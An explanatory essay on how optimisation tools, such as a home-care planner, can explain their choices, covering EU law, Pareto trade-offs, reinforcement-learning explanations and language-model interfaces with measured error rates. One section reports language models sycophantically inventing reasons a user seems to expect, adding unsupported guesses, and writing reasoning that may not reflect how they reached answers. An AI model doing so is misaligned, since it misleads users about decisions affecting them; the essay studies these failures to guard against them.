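In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.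 If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what to disclose.

When a tool allocates limited resources, an answer that covers only the person's own data may leave out the main reason for the choice. The budget might limit the mother to 6 hours of physiotherapy, whatever her record contains.

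Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public services, and it applies even if a person made the final decision. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same classification, so the later date probably matters more in practice. The Act's introductory text also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which could leave a tool like the care planner outside the Act.

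## How can a tool show the trade-offs between its objectives?

The care plan's score of 88 combines hours of home care and hours of physiotherapy, which the family may want to weigh for themselves. If the tool treats these as separate objectives to maximize, it can discard any plan when another permitted plan offers more of one and no less of the other. For example, it can discard 8 hours of physiotherapy with no home care, because the budget covers 4 hours of home care in addition to those 8 hours.

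The plans that remain are Pareto-optimal, meaning no permitted plan does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Together they form the Pareto frontier, which for the care plan is two straight lines on the graph. The first runs from 14 hours of home care and no physiotherapy to the chosen plan, which has 8 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy. Along this line, each extra hour of physiotherapy reduces home care by 1 hour. The second runs from the chosen plan to the plan with 4 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy, and each extra hour of physiotherapy reduces home care by 2 hours.

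### What a weight leaves out

Most tools pick one plan from the frontier with a weighted sum, multiplying each objective by its weight and adding the results. The care tool gives 5 points per hour of home care and 8 per hour of physiotherapy, so it treats an hour of physiotherapy as worth 1.6 hours of home care. Only this ratio matters, so weights of 50 and 80 would give the same plan. The tool adds physiotherapy while each extra hour takes away 1 hour of home care, and stops when it would take away 2.

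Any physiotherapy score between 5 and 10 gives the same plan, so the family learns very little from a screen that displays "physiotherapy: 8". They would learn more from reading that the tool will give up 1.6 hours of home care for an hour of physiotherapy, and that the next hour of physiotherapy would mean giving up 2 hours of home care. They can disagree with a trade-off stated in hours even if they don't know what a point in the score means.

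Weights also make awkward controls. If a slider divided 100 per cent between the two objectives, the plan would contain no physiotherapy until its weight reached 50 per cent. Physiotherapy would then jump to 6 hours, stay there until 67 per cent, and jump to 8. Someone who moved the slider from 51 to 66 would see no change and might think it was broken. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), which describes a conversational tool from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, adds that differences in units and scales make weights hard to interpret even for people willing to set them.

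A weighted sum cannot select some Pareto-optimal plans, whatever the weights. Suppose the agency sold only three packages: 14 hours of home care and no physiotherapy, 9 hours and 3, or 4 hours and 8. None of them beats another on both objectives. If an hour of home care scores 5 points, the middle package beats the first only if an hour of physiotherapy scores more than 8.33, and beats the third only if it scores less than 5. No score meets both conditions, so a weighted sum will never choose the middle package, although a family might well want it. The tool can find it by using a limit instead of a weight, such as "at least 3 hours of physiotherapy, and as much home care as possible".

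### Alternatives the user didn't have to name

A why-not question requires the user to have an alternative in mind, and many users don't. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a planner that finds the alternatives itself. In the paper's example, a robot should cross a building quickly, avoid hitting obstacles, and avoid disturbing people in private areas. The planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and disturbance. Because the robot might hit an obstacle or miss it, each quantity is an average over the possible outcomes, such as 0.8 expected collisions.

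To explain the chosen route, the tool goes through the objectives one by one:

1. It takes an objective, such as travel time, and requires a new route to improve on it by at least a set amount.
2. Among the routes that do, it finds the one with the lowest weighted cost on the other objectives. It keeps a very small weight on travel time as well, so that it doesn't overlook a faster route that is equally good in every other way. This makes the new route Pareto-optimal.
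3. It reports what the new route would gain, what it would lose, and that the gain is not worth the loss.

If no route improves on an objective, the tool reports that the chosen route already has the best possible value for it.

In one example, the alternative is 5 minutes faster but has 0.4 more expected collisions. Users understand minutes and collisions, but a total intrusiveness penalty wouldn't mean anything to them, because the designers made up the scale. So the tool counts the locations at each level of intrusiveness, and might report that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

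For the care plan, their template could produce these two explanations:

- "I could provide 2 more hours of physiotherapy by planning 4 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy instead. However, this would take away 4 hours of home care. I decided not to do that because the extra physiotherapy is not worth the lost home care."
- "I could provide 6 more hours of home care by planning 14 hours of home care and no physiotherapy instead. However, this would take away 6 hours of physiotherapy. I decided not to do that because the extra home care is not worth the lost physiotherapy."

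The first two sentences of each are facts about the model. The third is a value judgement that depends on the weights, but the word "I" makes this hard to see. A more honest ending would give the exchange rate and say whose it is: "The agency values an hour of physiotherapy as much as 1.6 hours of home care, and here an extra hour of physiotherapy would mean giving up 2 hours of home care."

This shows the user how much of one wish she would lose to get more of another, whereas a minimal conflict between wishes shows only that she can't have both. In an online experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, this also helped people judge whether a route suited a given set of priorities.

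### How different the alternative should be

If any improvement counts, the tool may again offer a plan with just one extra minute of physiotherapy. Sukkerd and colleagues point out that comparing two nearly identical plans may not help anyone understand the trade-off. But if the designer requires a large improvement, there may be no plan that achieves it. Three more hours of physiotherapy, for example, would exceed the cap.

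Their solution is to make the size of the improvement a soft constraint. The new plan mustn't be worse than the old one on the objective in question, and it loses points for each unit by which it misses the target. This penalty needs tuning. In the care plan, each extra hour of physiotherapy displaces home care worth 10 points, so with a penalty of 9 points per missing hour, the tool would offer the existing plan again as the alternative. With a penalty of 11 points, it would offer 4 and 8.

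The size of the step also affects how good the chosen plan looks. The plan with 8 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy seems obviously right when compared with 14 hours of home care and no physiotherapy, but it seems like one of several reasonable options when compared with 9 and 5, which scores only 3 points less. A designer could make almost any plan look sensible by comparing it only with extremes.

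Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of target open, but suggest that it could come from the user's own question. That seems best when the user has one. Otherwise the tool could start with a step that matters in daily life, such as one extra visit, and let the user change it. With one alternative per objective, a user with three objectives still sees at most three other plans, and the one she would have preferred may not be among them.

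### Plots of the whole frontier

A tool can display the whole frontier instead of a few selected alternatives. With two objectives, the frontier is a single curve, and the reader can see where further gains in one objective require larger losses in the other. Showing this is much harder with more objectives. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of tools for exploring the solutions on a frontier, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) note that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of these solutions.

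A common display is the parallel coordinates plot, which has a vertical axis for each objective and draws each solution as a line across all the axes. It keeps the actual values, but hundreds of lines obscure one another. Another option is to plot the objectives in pairs, which takes 10 plots for five objectives and 45 for ten, and the user has to follow the same solution from plot to plot. Osika and colleagues cite research that found a limit on how many dimensions a person can consider at once.

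Sometimes a sentence would tell users more than a plot. In one group of test problems, *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (2025) found that no solution had good values on more than two objectives at once. A planner who knows this can decide which two matter most, and the solver can then search only the region where those two have good values.

Oprean, Spence and colleagues (2019), in *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, tested how well people use trade-off diagrams. The 142 participants chose how much waste a factory could discharge into a lake. Discharging more waste raised economic benefits but harmed the water. Some participants moved sliders and watched the diagram change, while others saw six fixed examples. Each participant's score was the share of randomly generated strategies that lay further from the frontier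 than their own choice.

With two objectives and two sliders, the group with working sliders averaged 0.74 and the group with fixed examples averaged 0.55. When a third objective was added, the reliability of the lake's ecosystem, the slider group averaged 0.43 and the fixed-example group 0.57. Picking a strategy at random would average about 0.5, so the slider group did no better than chance. Oprean and colleagues suggest that people with fixed examples had to think harder about the system, or copied a good example.

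Some participants saw labels such as "water quality" and others saw only letters. Those with labels correctly answered 59 per cent of the questions about how the system worked, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. Despite understanding the system better, they chose worse strategies in two of the single-objective decisions. The paper's results don't support the claim in its closing advice that the labels led to better decisions.

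### Choosing a point on the frontier

The participants in the lake study had to find the frontier themselves. A tool with a solver can find it and offer only Pareto-optimal plans, so the user just has to choose among them.

Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, tested three controls for balancing objectives, with 24 people choosing routes for a robot. The routes differed in how quick, stealthy and safe they were. Participants could mix three colours on a painter's palette, move three sliders, or point to a spot in a coloured triangle. The tool then highlighted the route whose strengths best matched the balance they had set. All three controls reached at least 90 per cent accuracy, but the triangle took longer to use than the other two and people found it more demanding.

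That accuracy figure overstates how well the controls work. It measures how closely the direction of a participant's mixture matches the one the instructions called for. If the instructions are to be quick and safe, the tool's starting position, an equal mixture of all three qualities, already scores 82 per cent. Shaikh and Goodrich also told participants which trade-off to find, so the study shows that people can enter a preference they have been given, but not whether the controls help them work out their own.

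### Which weight is responsible?

People who use a scheduling tool every day often have to adjust the weights on its objectives by trial and error. *Preference Explanation and Decision Support for Multi-Objective Real-World Test Laboratory Scheduling* (Mischek and Musliu, 2024) describes a tool that advises them on which weights to change. The tool schedules tests in an industrial laboratory and has five objectives, including few separate jobs, few employees per project and short completion times.

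The advice uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a payout among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are the weights, and the payout is the value of one objective in the chosen schedule. The tool computes the schedule it would choose for each subset of the weights, with the rest set to zero. A weight's Shapley value is its average effect on that objective over all the orders in which the tool could switch the weights on.

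For the hours of physiotherapy in the care plan, there are four combinations:

| Weights switched on | Hours of physiotherapy |
|---|---|
| Neither (an empty plan) | 0 |
| Home care only | 0 |
| Physiotherapy only | 8 |
| Both | 6 |

The physiotherapy weight adds 8 hours if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7. The home care weight adds nothing if it comes first and removes 2 hours if it comes second, so its value is −1. The two values add up to the 6 hours in the plan.

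When a scheduler wants to improve one objective, the tool suggests raising its weight and lowering the weight that harms it most. Mischek and Musliu tested this advice on 27 scheduling problems, multiplying or dividing the weights by 1.5, 2 or 10. Following it improved the objective in 39.4 per cent of trials, more often than any of the four other strategies they tried, such as changing only one of the two weights or lowering a random one.

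That figure is better than it may seem, because many changes of weight, such as raising the care plan's physiotherapy score from 8 to 9, have no effect on the plan. The researchers report that the advice gave the best result possible from such an adjustment 81.4 per cent of the time, but this apparently includes many cases in which no adjustment would have helped. Their measure of success also leaves out how much worse the plan did on the other objectives.

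The tool displays the Shapley values as arrows below a parallel coordinates plot. Two schedulers from the laboratory tried it, and both asked what the arrows meant. Once they knew, they expected the arrows to be useful, and they liked seeing alternatives instead of a single best schedule. This is weak evidence because there were only two testers, both from a partner company, but the laboratory has since adopted the tool for its daily work.

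The schedulers also wanted to pick a schedule and have the tool find weights that would make it the best. Inverse optimisation can do this for many schedules, but no such weights exist for one like the middle care package.

### Agents that learn what to do

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent has no written list of rules to search. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward. For each situation s and action a, many agents learn a number Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect after taking that action. These agents take the action with the highest number, but that number doesn't show what they give up on one objective to gain on another.

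Reward decomposition splits this number into parts. The designer sorts the rewards into types that people can understand, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies in a strategy game, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows each type of expected reward as a bar, so that a user can compare two actions type by type. Suppose a delivery robot predicts rewards of −14 for time and −1 for collisions if it takes a detour, and −10 and −6 if it goes straight on. The detour has the higher total, −15 against −16, because it loses 4 on time but gains 5 on collisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this list of gains and losses a reward difference explanation, and describes a more compact version called the minimal sufficient explanation.

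The same subtraction works for the care plan. Compared with 4 and 8, the chosen plan gains 20 points for home care and loses 16 for physiotherapy. The care tool's figures follow from its rules, but the robot's bars show predictions it has learned, so if the robot underestimates the risk of collision, the bars will show too little risk. The bars also explain one action at a time, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues compare whole plans.

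*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to choose the reward types by rewriting the agent's reward code as separate, named components. A program can check that the components add up to the original reward, but not that each name describes its component, so a person has to check the names.

In user studies with Pac-Man and a motorway driving game, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that the bars helped people tell which rewards an agent prioritised. Adding clips of the agent's behaviour gave no overall improvement over the bars alone. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in this field routinely evaluate explanations without consulting people.

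Newer agents can take the user's weights as an input and adjust their behaviour to match. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tries to find which of an agent's habits produce the trade-off at a given setting of the weights. It records the agent, cuts the recordings into short sequences and groups similar ones. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the sequences and further copies that each leave out one group.

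For a simulated two-legged runner with equal weights on speed and saving energy, one group consisted of small, slow hops. The copy trained without them scored 34 per cent higher on speed and 15 per cent lower on saving energy, so the agent seems to use the hops to save energy. The paper's discussion section states the reverse, but its table and its description of the movements both support this reading. The evidence is indirect because it comes from copies, and even the copy trained on everything scored 10 per cent lower on speed than the original agent. Rajapakse and colleagues also don't indicate how much the scores would vary if they retrained the copies, and they didn't test the explanations on users.

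### When people don't yet know what they want

These explanations assume that users have preferences which a plan can match or miss. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often form preferences only when they have to choose, and that these preferences depend on context. The daughter may have no opinion on whether an hour of physiotherapy is worth 1.6 hours of home care until she sees that a seventh hour would mean giving up 2. If so, a tool that describes the swap as "not worth it" is relying on a number she never had a chance to consider.

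The usual reply is that tools should help people revise their choices repeatedly instead of justifying one answer. Researchers have worked on interactive methods for this since the 1970s, and Ceyhan describes several. In a reference-point method, the user names the level she hopes to reach on each objective, and the tool finds Pareto-optimal plans close to those levels. In NIMBUS, she looks at a plan and marks each objective as one to improve, keep as it is or allow to get worse.

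NAUTILUS starts from a plan that is poor on every objective and improves it in steps. For the care plan, it could start with 4 hours of home care and no physiotherapy. When the plan reached 8 hours of home care and 4 of physiotherapy, the family could still go up to 10 hours of home care or 6 of physiotherapy, but not both. They would see their options narrow without having to give up hours they had already been shown.

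ParetoChat lets people make such requests in ordinary language. Ceyhan used it on a past set of 349 food orders and 284 couriers, first asking for a balanced solution, then for the extremes, then for something "between" two earlier results. Sorted by delivery delay, the seven solutions show how the exchange rate changes:

| Total delivery delay (minutes) | Total travel to pickups (minutes) | Extra delay per minute of travel saved, compared with the row above |
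|---|---|---|
| 144 | 381 | – |
| 158 | 350 | 0.5 |
| 166 | 340 | 0.8 |
| 177 | 329 | 1.0 |
| 204 | 314 | 1.8 |
| 230 | 307 | 3.7 |
| 368 | 286 | 6.6 |

A manager who first asked for the least travel might well change her mind after seeing that saving the last 21 minutes of travel would delay deliveries by 138 minutes. The last three solutions also add 9 minutes of delay at pickup. The company's solver doesn't guarantee that any of the seven solutions is exactly on the frontier.

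Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two older methods on standard test problems, using a language model in place of a human user. With ParetoChat, the simulated user looked at 5 to 7 solutions on average, compared with 9 to 25 for the older methods. When its hidden preferences gave less value to each further improvement, as people's often do, ParetoChat led it to worse final choices on all four types of problem. The preferences were fixed from the start, so the test can't show whether a conversation helps people whose preferences are still forming.

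A tool that learns from the user's choices should let her see what it has learned. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) represents the preferences as a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read and dispute. Users may also want different information at different stages. Kaliszewski and Michalowski suggest that users look first at the objectives' values and judge by trade-offs later, when they are closer to a decision.

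Repeated revision makes most sense when the choice affects only the person making it. If a tool divides carers between families, its weights are a policy, and letting each family adjust them would be unfair to the others. The agency should instead state its exchange rate and defend it. But for the care plan, every option on the frontier costs £400 or less and uses at most 14 staff hours, so the agency could show the family the whole frontier and let them choose without affecting anyone else.

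## Can a language model put these answers into words without errors?

The daughter would probably rather type "Why not 7 hours of physiotherapy?" than write y = 7. Tools such as *OptiChat* and ParetoChat let people do this by using a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It can do up to three jobs:

1. It translates the question into something the solver can use, in this case the constraint y = 7.
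2. It calls the solver. With that constraint, the best plan has 6 hours of home care and 7 of physiotherapy, and scores 86.
3. It puts the result into words, such as "A seventh hour of physiotherapy would take away 2 hours of home care and lower the score by 2 points."

The language model can fail at each job. It may write a constraint the daughter didn't mean, answer without calling the solver, or add a reason the solver never found. She sees only the final sentence, which may read just as well despite any of these errors.

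### Answers without the solver

A language model will produce an explanation even if it isn't connected to a solver. The daughter might read that physiotherapy stops at 6 hours because more would tire her mother. That explanation is sensible but wrong, because the decision model contains nothing about tiredness.

Lera-Leri and colleagues give an example from their degree planner. The plan has Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and a student asks why it isn't in semester 3. Nothing prevents this, and a plan with the course in semester 3 is just as good. A language model given only the plan and the course data replied that the move would break the prerequisites of courses earlier in the plan. But Programming Techniques, which requires Programming Fundamentals, doesn't come until semester 4.

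The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what the user seems to believe. Why-not questions encourage it because a user who asks one seems to believe that there is a reason. Having the solver search for a conflict first would prevent the mistake, because it would find none.

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer (Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Even an accurate record would only describe how the language model produced its sentence, not how the solver arrived at the plan, which is what the daughter wants to know. Anyone can also test a reason that comes from the solver. If the tool names the budget as the obstacle, they can raise the budget, solve again and see whether the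 obstacle has gone.

The language model could try to solve the problem itself. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) tested this on power networks with 14, 30 and 118 connection points. All the models tested often broke the equations that describe how power flows through the network, which made up about 40 per cent of the constraints. Models that reason step by step weren't consistently better. Stronger models may solve such problems, but their explanations would still need checking against the plan the tool chose.

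### Leaving the calculation to the solver

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, a Microsoft system in which a solver does the calculation. In one example, a coffee company buys beans from three suppliers, and a user asks what would happen if supplier 1 couldn't ship to one of the roasteries. The language model receives the question, along with sample questions and the code that answers them, and writes code that adds this restriction to the decision model. A safeguard checks the code and sends it back for repair if it fails. The solver then finds a new plan, and the language model describes it.

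OptiGuide averaged 93 per cent accuracy across five test scenarios with GPT-4. A safeguard like OptiGuide's can catch code that doesn't run, but it can't easily detect working code that excludes the wrong supplier.

Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, describe how Microsoft uses this approach to help the planners who assign servers to its data centres. The system still uses GPT-4 and is about 90 per cent accurate. The researchers estimate that it saves planners around 23 per cent of the time they spend investigating these assignments, but they don't explain how they measured this, and three of the four work at Microsoft. They also claim the faster answers are no less accurate, but don't report how often the engineers who used to answer such questions were right. At 90 per cent accuracy, a planner who asks ten questions a day gets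 about one wrong answer, and has no easy way to tell which one.

### Why-not questions had the lowest scores

Chen and colleagues break down *OptiChat*'s accuracy by type of question. They recruited 29 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with at least a year's experience in optimisation. These participants wrote 172 questions, with answers, about 24 optimisation models from areas such as supply chains, oil refining and transport.

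| Type of question | What the user wants to know | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | How to repair a model that allows no plan | 84.6% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval | A value in the data or the plan | 92.3% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Sensitivity | How much the score depends on a number | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| What-if | The effect of a particular change | 94.9% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
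| Why-not | Why the plan isn't different | 54.1% | 62.2% | 78.4% |

Judging from the percentages, there were 37 why-not questions, and o3 got 8 of them wrong. With so few questions, its true accuracy could be from about 63 to 89 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did worst overall but scored 62.2 per cent on why-not questions, better than GPT-4o and the same as GPT-4.1.

For the other four types of question, the language model chooses a function the researchers wrote in advance and fills in the details, such as which limit to change. A why-not question can be about any feature of a plan, so the model has to write the constraint itself.

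The researchers also removed the ready-made functions, so that the language models had to write code for every question. Accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94.4 per cent to zero for both GPT-4.1 and o3. On diagnosing questions, GPT-4.1 fell to zero and o3 to 33.3 per cent. The researchers found that the models struggled to write code that retrieves shadow prices or minimal conflicts from the solver. On what-if questions, o3 did slightly better without the functions, scoring 92.3 per cent.

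The zeros are surprising because a language model could estimate a shadow price by raising a limit by one unit and solving again. The paper doesn't explain how answers that used this method were marked. Still, the result is a good reason to have experts write and test the standard calculations once, instead of asking a language model to invent them for every question.

These scores are a poor measure of how accurately the language model worded its answers. For the four types with ready-made functions, an answer counted as correct if the model chose the right function and details. The researchers report that the model always described the results accurately when it did this, but they give no separate score for the descriptions.

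Newer language models have superseded all four of those tested. The closest recent figures are for the harder job of writing a whole optimisation model from a description. In *ORPilot*, Xie (2026) tested one tool on a set of industrial problems, and it got 46 per cent right with GPT-4o and 75 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), 11 general-purpose language models attempted 561 tasks, and 69.1 per cent of the results had the correct best score. Adding one constraint should be easier, so why-not answers have probably improved since *OptiChat*, but some errors may well remain.

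### A fluent answer to a slightly different question

Chen and colleagues divide the errors into three kinds. In a syntax error, the code or function call doesn't work. In a classification error, the language model mistakes one type of question for another. In a logic error, the code runs but doesn't represent what the user meant. The model could make any of these errors with the daughter's question about 7 hours of physiotherapy.

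| What the language model does | Error | Best plan (home care, physiotherapy) | What the daughter might read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires y = 7 | None | 6 and 7, scoring 86 | "7 hours would lower the score by 2 points." |
| Uses a variable that doesn't exist | Syntax | None | An error message |
| Lowers the physiotherapy cap to 7 | Classification | 8 and 6, scoring 88 | "7 hours would make no difference to the score." |
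| Requires x = 7 | Logic | 7 and 6.5, scoring 87 | "7 hours would lower the score by 1 point." |

The last two answers are the most dangerous because the figures are right for the question the solver received, so the daughter has no reason to doubt them. If she reads that 7 hours would make no difference, she may well ask the agency for a seventh hour without realising that her mother would then lose 2 hours of home care.

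Better language models may not make such errors less common. Syntax errors accounted for 46.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's errors but only 10 per cent of o3's, while the share of logic errors rose from 21.9 to 65 per cent. The paper gives only percentages, but they fit totals of 32 errors for GPT-4.1 and 20 for o3. With those totals, syntax errors fell from 15 to 2, while the other two kinds together rose from 17 to 18. Nearly all the improvement would then be in errors that users are likely to notice anyway. This doesn't mean that o3 understands questions less well, since code that crashes can't return an answer to the wrong question.

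The designers can also introduce errors. *OptiChat*'s instructions to its language model include a worked example in which a user asks why production cost shouldn't be larger than transportation cost. The code should require it to be larger, but it requires production cost to be no larger than transportation cost, which the question implies is already true of the chosen plan. The solver would return a plan with the same score, and the user would conclude that her alternative is just as good. The paper doesn't show whether this example contributed to the low scores on why-not questions.

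Even when the model translates a question correctly, the answer can depend on one word. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* treats "Can this wish be satisfied?" as asking whether it is possible without giving up anything the plan already achieves, and "How can it be satisfied?" as asking what the user would have to give up. Suppose the family's plan has 9 hours of home care and 5 of physiotherapy, and the daughter asks, "Can we have £40 left over?" On the first reading, the answer is no. On the second, the answer is yes, if she gives up one of the other two wishes. People often say "can we" when they mean "how could we", so after hearing the first answer she might stop asking and never learn about the trade-off.

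### What gets lost in the wording

After the solver finds the right reasons, the language model has to report them. Lera-Leri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 130 why-not questions, half about degree plans and half about project schedules. For each question, the model wrote one explanation from a plain list of the reasons in the conflict and another from the graph, which also shows which reasons concern the same decisions. They measured each explanation's length, its reading level in years of education, and the share of the reasons it mentioned.

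| | Degree plans, list | Degree plans, graph | Project schedules, list | Project schedules, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned | 64% | 84% | 69% | 85% |
| Words | 62 | 82 | 85 | 107 |
| Reading level (years) | 20.9 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 15.6 |

When there were fewer than five reasons, GPT-4o mentioned them all with or without the graph. The graph helped most with five to ten reasons. But even with the graph, the explanations left out about one reason in six on average, and those for bachelor's students had a reading level of about 21 years of education. Long course names may partly explain the high reading level.

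According to the paper's abstract, the graph also reduces errors, but the results include no count of errors. Completeness measures whether an explanation mentions a reason, not whether it states that reason correctly.

The paper's main example explains why Programming Fundamentals can't move to semester 4. The rules require either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming before Operating Systems Programming. The explanation names both courses and says that "these subjects" need to come first, so a student would think both are compulsory, but the recommended plan includes only one of them. The researchers still describe the explanation as free of mistakes, and it gets full marks for completeness.

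The explanation that GPT-4o wrote from the plain list mentions only three of the eight reasons. It also mentions the six-semester limit, which matters to the student and doesn't appear in the conflict, but the measure doesn't count this.

Language models can also add reasons that the solver didn't provide. In one of *OptiChat*'s published conversations, a manager asks why the plan includes two recovery centres, which process returned products, instead of one. The tool reports the solver's result that no plan with only one centre is possible. It then suggests that a single centre might lack capacity and cause bottlenecks. *OptiChat*'s standard code for why-not questions doesn't look for a minimal conflict, so this suggestion is apparently a guess, and only the word "might" distinguishes it from the solver's result.

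### Typing a question or choosing from a menu

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* tested whether people do better when they can type their questions than when they choose them from a menu. Its 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 wishes, each worth a certain number of points. There were 224 minimal conflicts between the wishes. One group chose questions from a menu and got template answers, while the other could type questions to GPT-4.1-mini, which also worded the answers. The same program found the conflicts for both groups.

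The group with the language model averaged 20.8 points out of 27 and the menu group averaged 20.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the language model rated the explanations more helpful. The study used a single task and participants who weren't professional planners, so specialists with more complicated questions might benefit more from typing them.

The researchers checked 100 of the questions put to the language model and found that it had interpreted 91 correctly. For most of the other nine, it either asked for clarification unnecessarily or answered from the earlier conversation when it should have looked up the conflicts. But the system itself had suggested about 62 per cent of all the questions in this group, and those should be easier to interpret. If the sample had the same mix and all nine errors were in questions people wrote themselves, the accuracy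 for those would be only about 76 per cent. The researchers didn't measure whether the worded answers were correct.

The suggestions were included because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions. So a text box doesn't remove the need for a menu, and may work best alongside one.

### Catching errors before they reach the user

Showing users a constraint in plain words matters even more when a language model wrote the constraint. The platform in the family-afternoon study shows users how it interpreted a question before answering. But a language model writes that description, which might repeat the user's words even if the constraint is wrong. A fixed template filled in from the constraint itself is safer. If the daughter asked about physiotherapy and reads "Home care set to 7 hours", she can see the mistake immediately.

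If a question is vague, the tool should ask what the user means. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example "Can we utilize factory F better?", where "better" could mean lower costs, higher output or steadier output. *ORPilot*, which builds new optimisation models, asks such questions one at a time. It then summarises the objective, the decisions and the constraints so the user can correct them before it starts.

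The tool can also check whether the chosen plan breaks the new constraint. It should, because a why-not question asks for something that the chosen plan lacks. If it doesn't, either the translation is wrong or the user has misread the plan. This test would catch the reversed constraint in *OptiChat*'s instructions and the lowered physiotherapy cap, because the plan with 6 hours satisfies that cap. It wouldn't catch x = 7, because the chosen plan has 8 hours of home care and so breaks that constraint. The user therefore still needs to see the constraint.

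A program can check the text by comparing every figure and named rule with the solver's output. This would catch invented numbers and missing reasons, but would probably miss an "or" changed to an "and". Templates are therefore better for the most important facts, such as whether the alternative is possible and what trade-offs it would involve. The language model can handle follow-up questions, as long as the tool marks anything that didn't come from the solver.

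### What engineers asked for

An accurate explanation can still be hard to use. Darm and colleagues used GPT-5 to word explanations of changes in an ore-crushing machine's settings, then showed them to two process engineers and a specialist in the machine. All three skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. They preferred rounded figures, such as 165 bar instead of 166.8, and percentages, such as "73% of max speed". The researchers removed the raw figures for each input's influence because they didn't help readers unfamiliar with the method.

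The revised explanations begin with a one-sentence summary. In the published example, the summary is that the system recommends lower pressure and roller speed because the operator wants less output and a slightly coarser product. The details follow, with each figure linked to a cause. The example ends by describing the changes as "small, stable, and well within operating limits". A reader can check "small" and "well within operating limits" against the published figures, but none of those figures measures stability, so a checking program should flag "stable".

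The feedback shows what people like to read, but not whether they would notice a wrong recommendation. Still, if readers skip the details, the first sentence has to include anything they must not miss. For the care plan, that sentence could be "Your mother could have 7 hours of physiotherapy, but she would lose 2 hours of home care." The costs and staff hours can come later.

Rounding can mislead users when a figure is close to a limit. With 8 hours of physiotherapy, the family would need a budget of £416 to match the current score of 88. If the tool rounded this to £400, they would think they already had enough money. The tool should round a figure only if the result stays on the same side of every limit.

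## Which mistakes in a system's choice can such explanations reveal?

An explanation can accurately describe the decision model even when the model is wrong about the world. The daughter can catch such a mistake only if the explanation includes something she can check against what she knows.

### A wrong limit

Suppose the family's budget is really £440, but a clerk typed £400. The best plan would be 6 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy, but the tool chooses 8 hours of home care and 6 of physiotherapy. The budget appears in the list of active constraints, and again in the answer if the daughter asks why her mother can't have 8 hours of physiotherapy.

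Anyone who knows the real budget will notice a wrong figure, as long as the tool displays it. "Limited by the budget" is equally true but gives the user nothing to check. Similarly, "the budget would have to rise from £400 to £440" exposes the mistake, while "this would take another £40" omits the current budget and could be mistaken for a request for money.

Now suppose the budget is right, but the model caps physiotherapy at 8 hours when the true cap is 5. The plan's 6 hours exceed the true cap but not the model's, so the tool doesn't list the cap as an active constraint. If the daughter asks about 8 hours, the tool cites the budget instead. It shows the wrong figure only if it lists every limit with its slack, or if she asks for more than 8 hours.

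A limit set too tight can change the choice only if the plan reaches it, in which case it will be on the list. (This holds for the original care plan, but not when hours come in blocks.) A limit set too loose can drop off the list, and this error is more serious because the plan may be impossible to carry out. Larger errors can also be harder to see. If the true budget is £400 and someone types £440, the plan costs £440 and the budget is on the list. If they type £500, the tool chooses the same £440 plan, which leaves £60 unspent, so the budget drops off the list.

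### A wrong score

Suppose an hour of physiotherapy should earn 11 points instead of 8. The plan with 4 hours of home care and 8 hours of physiotherapy is then worth 108 points, and the chosen plan is worth 106. But the tool still counts physiotherapy at 8 points an hour, so it reports that the first plan is 4 points worse than the chosen one.

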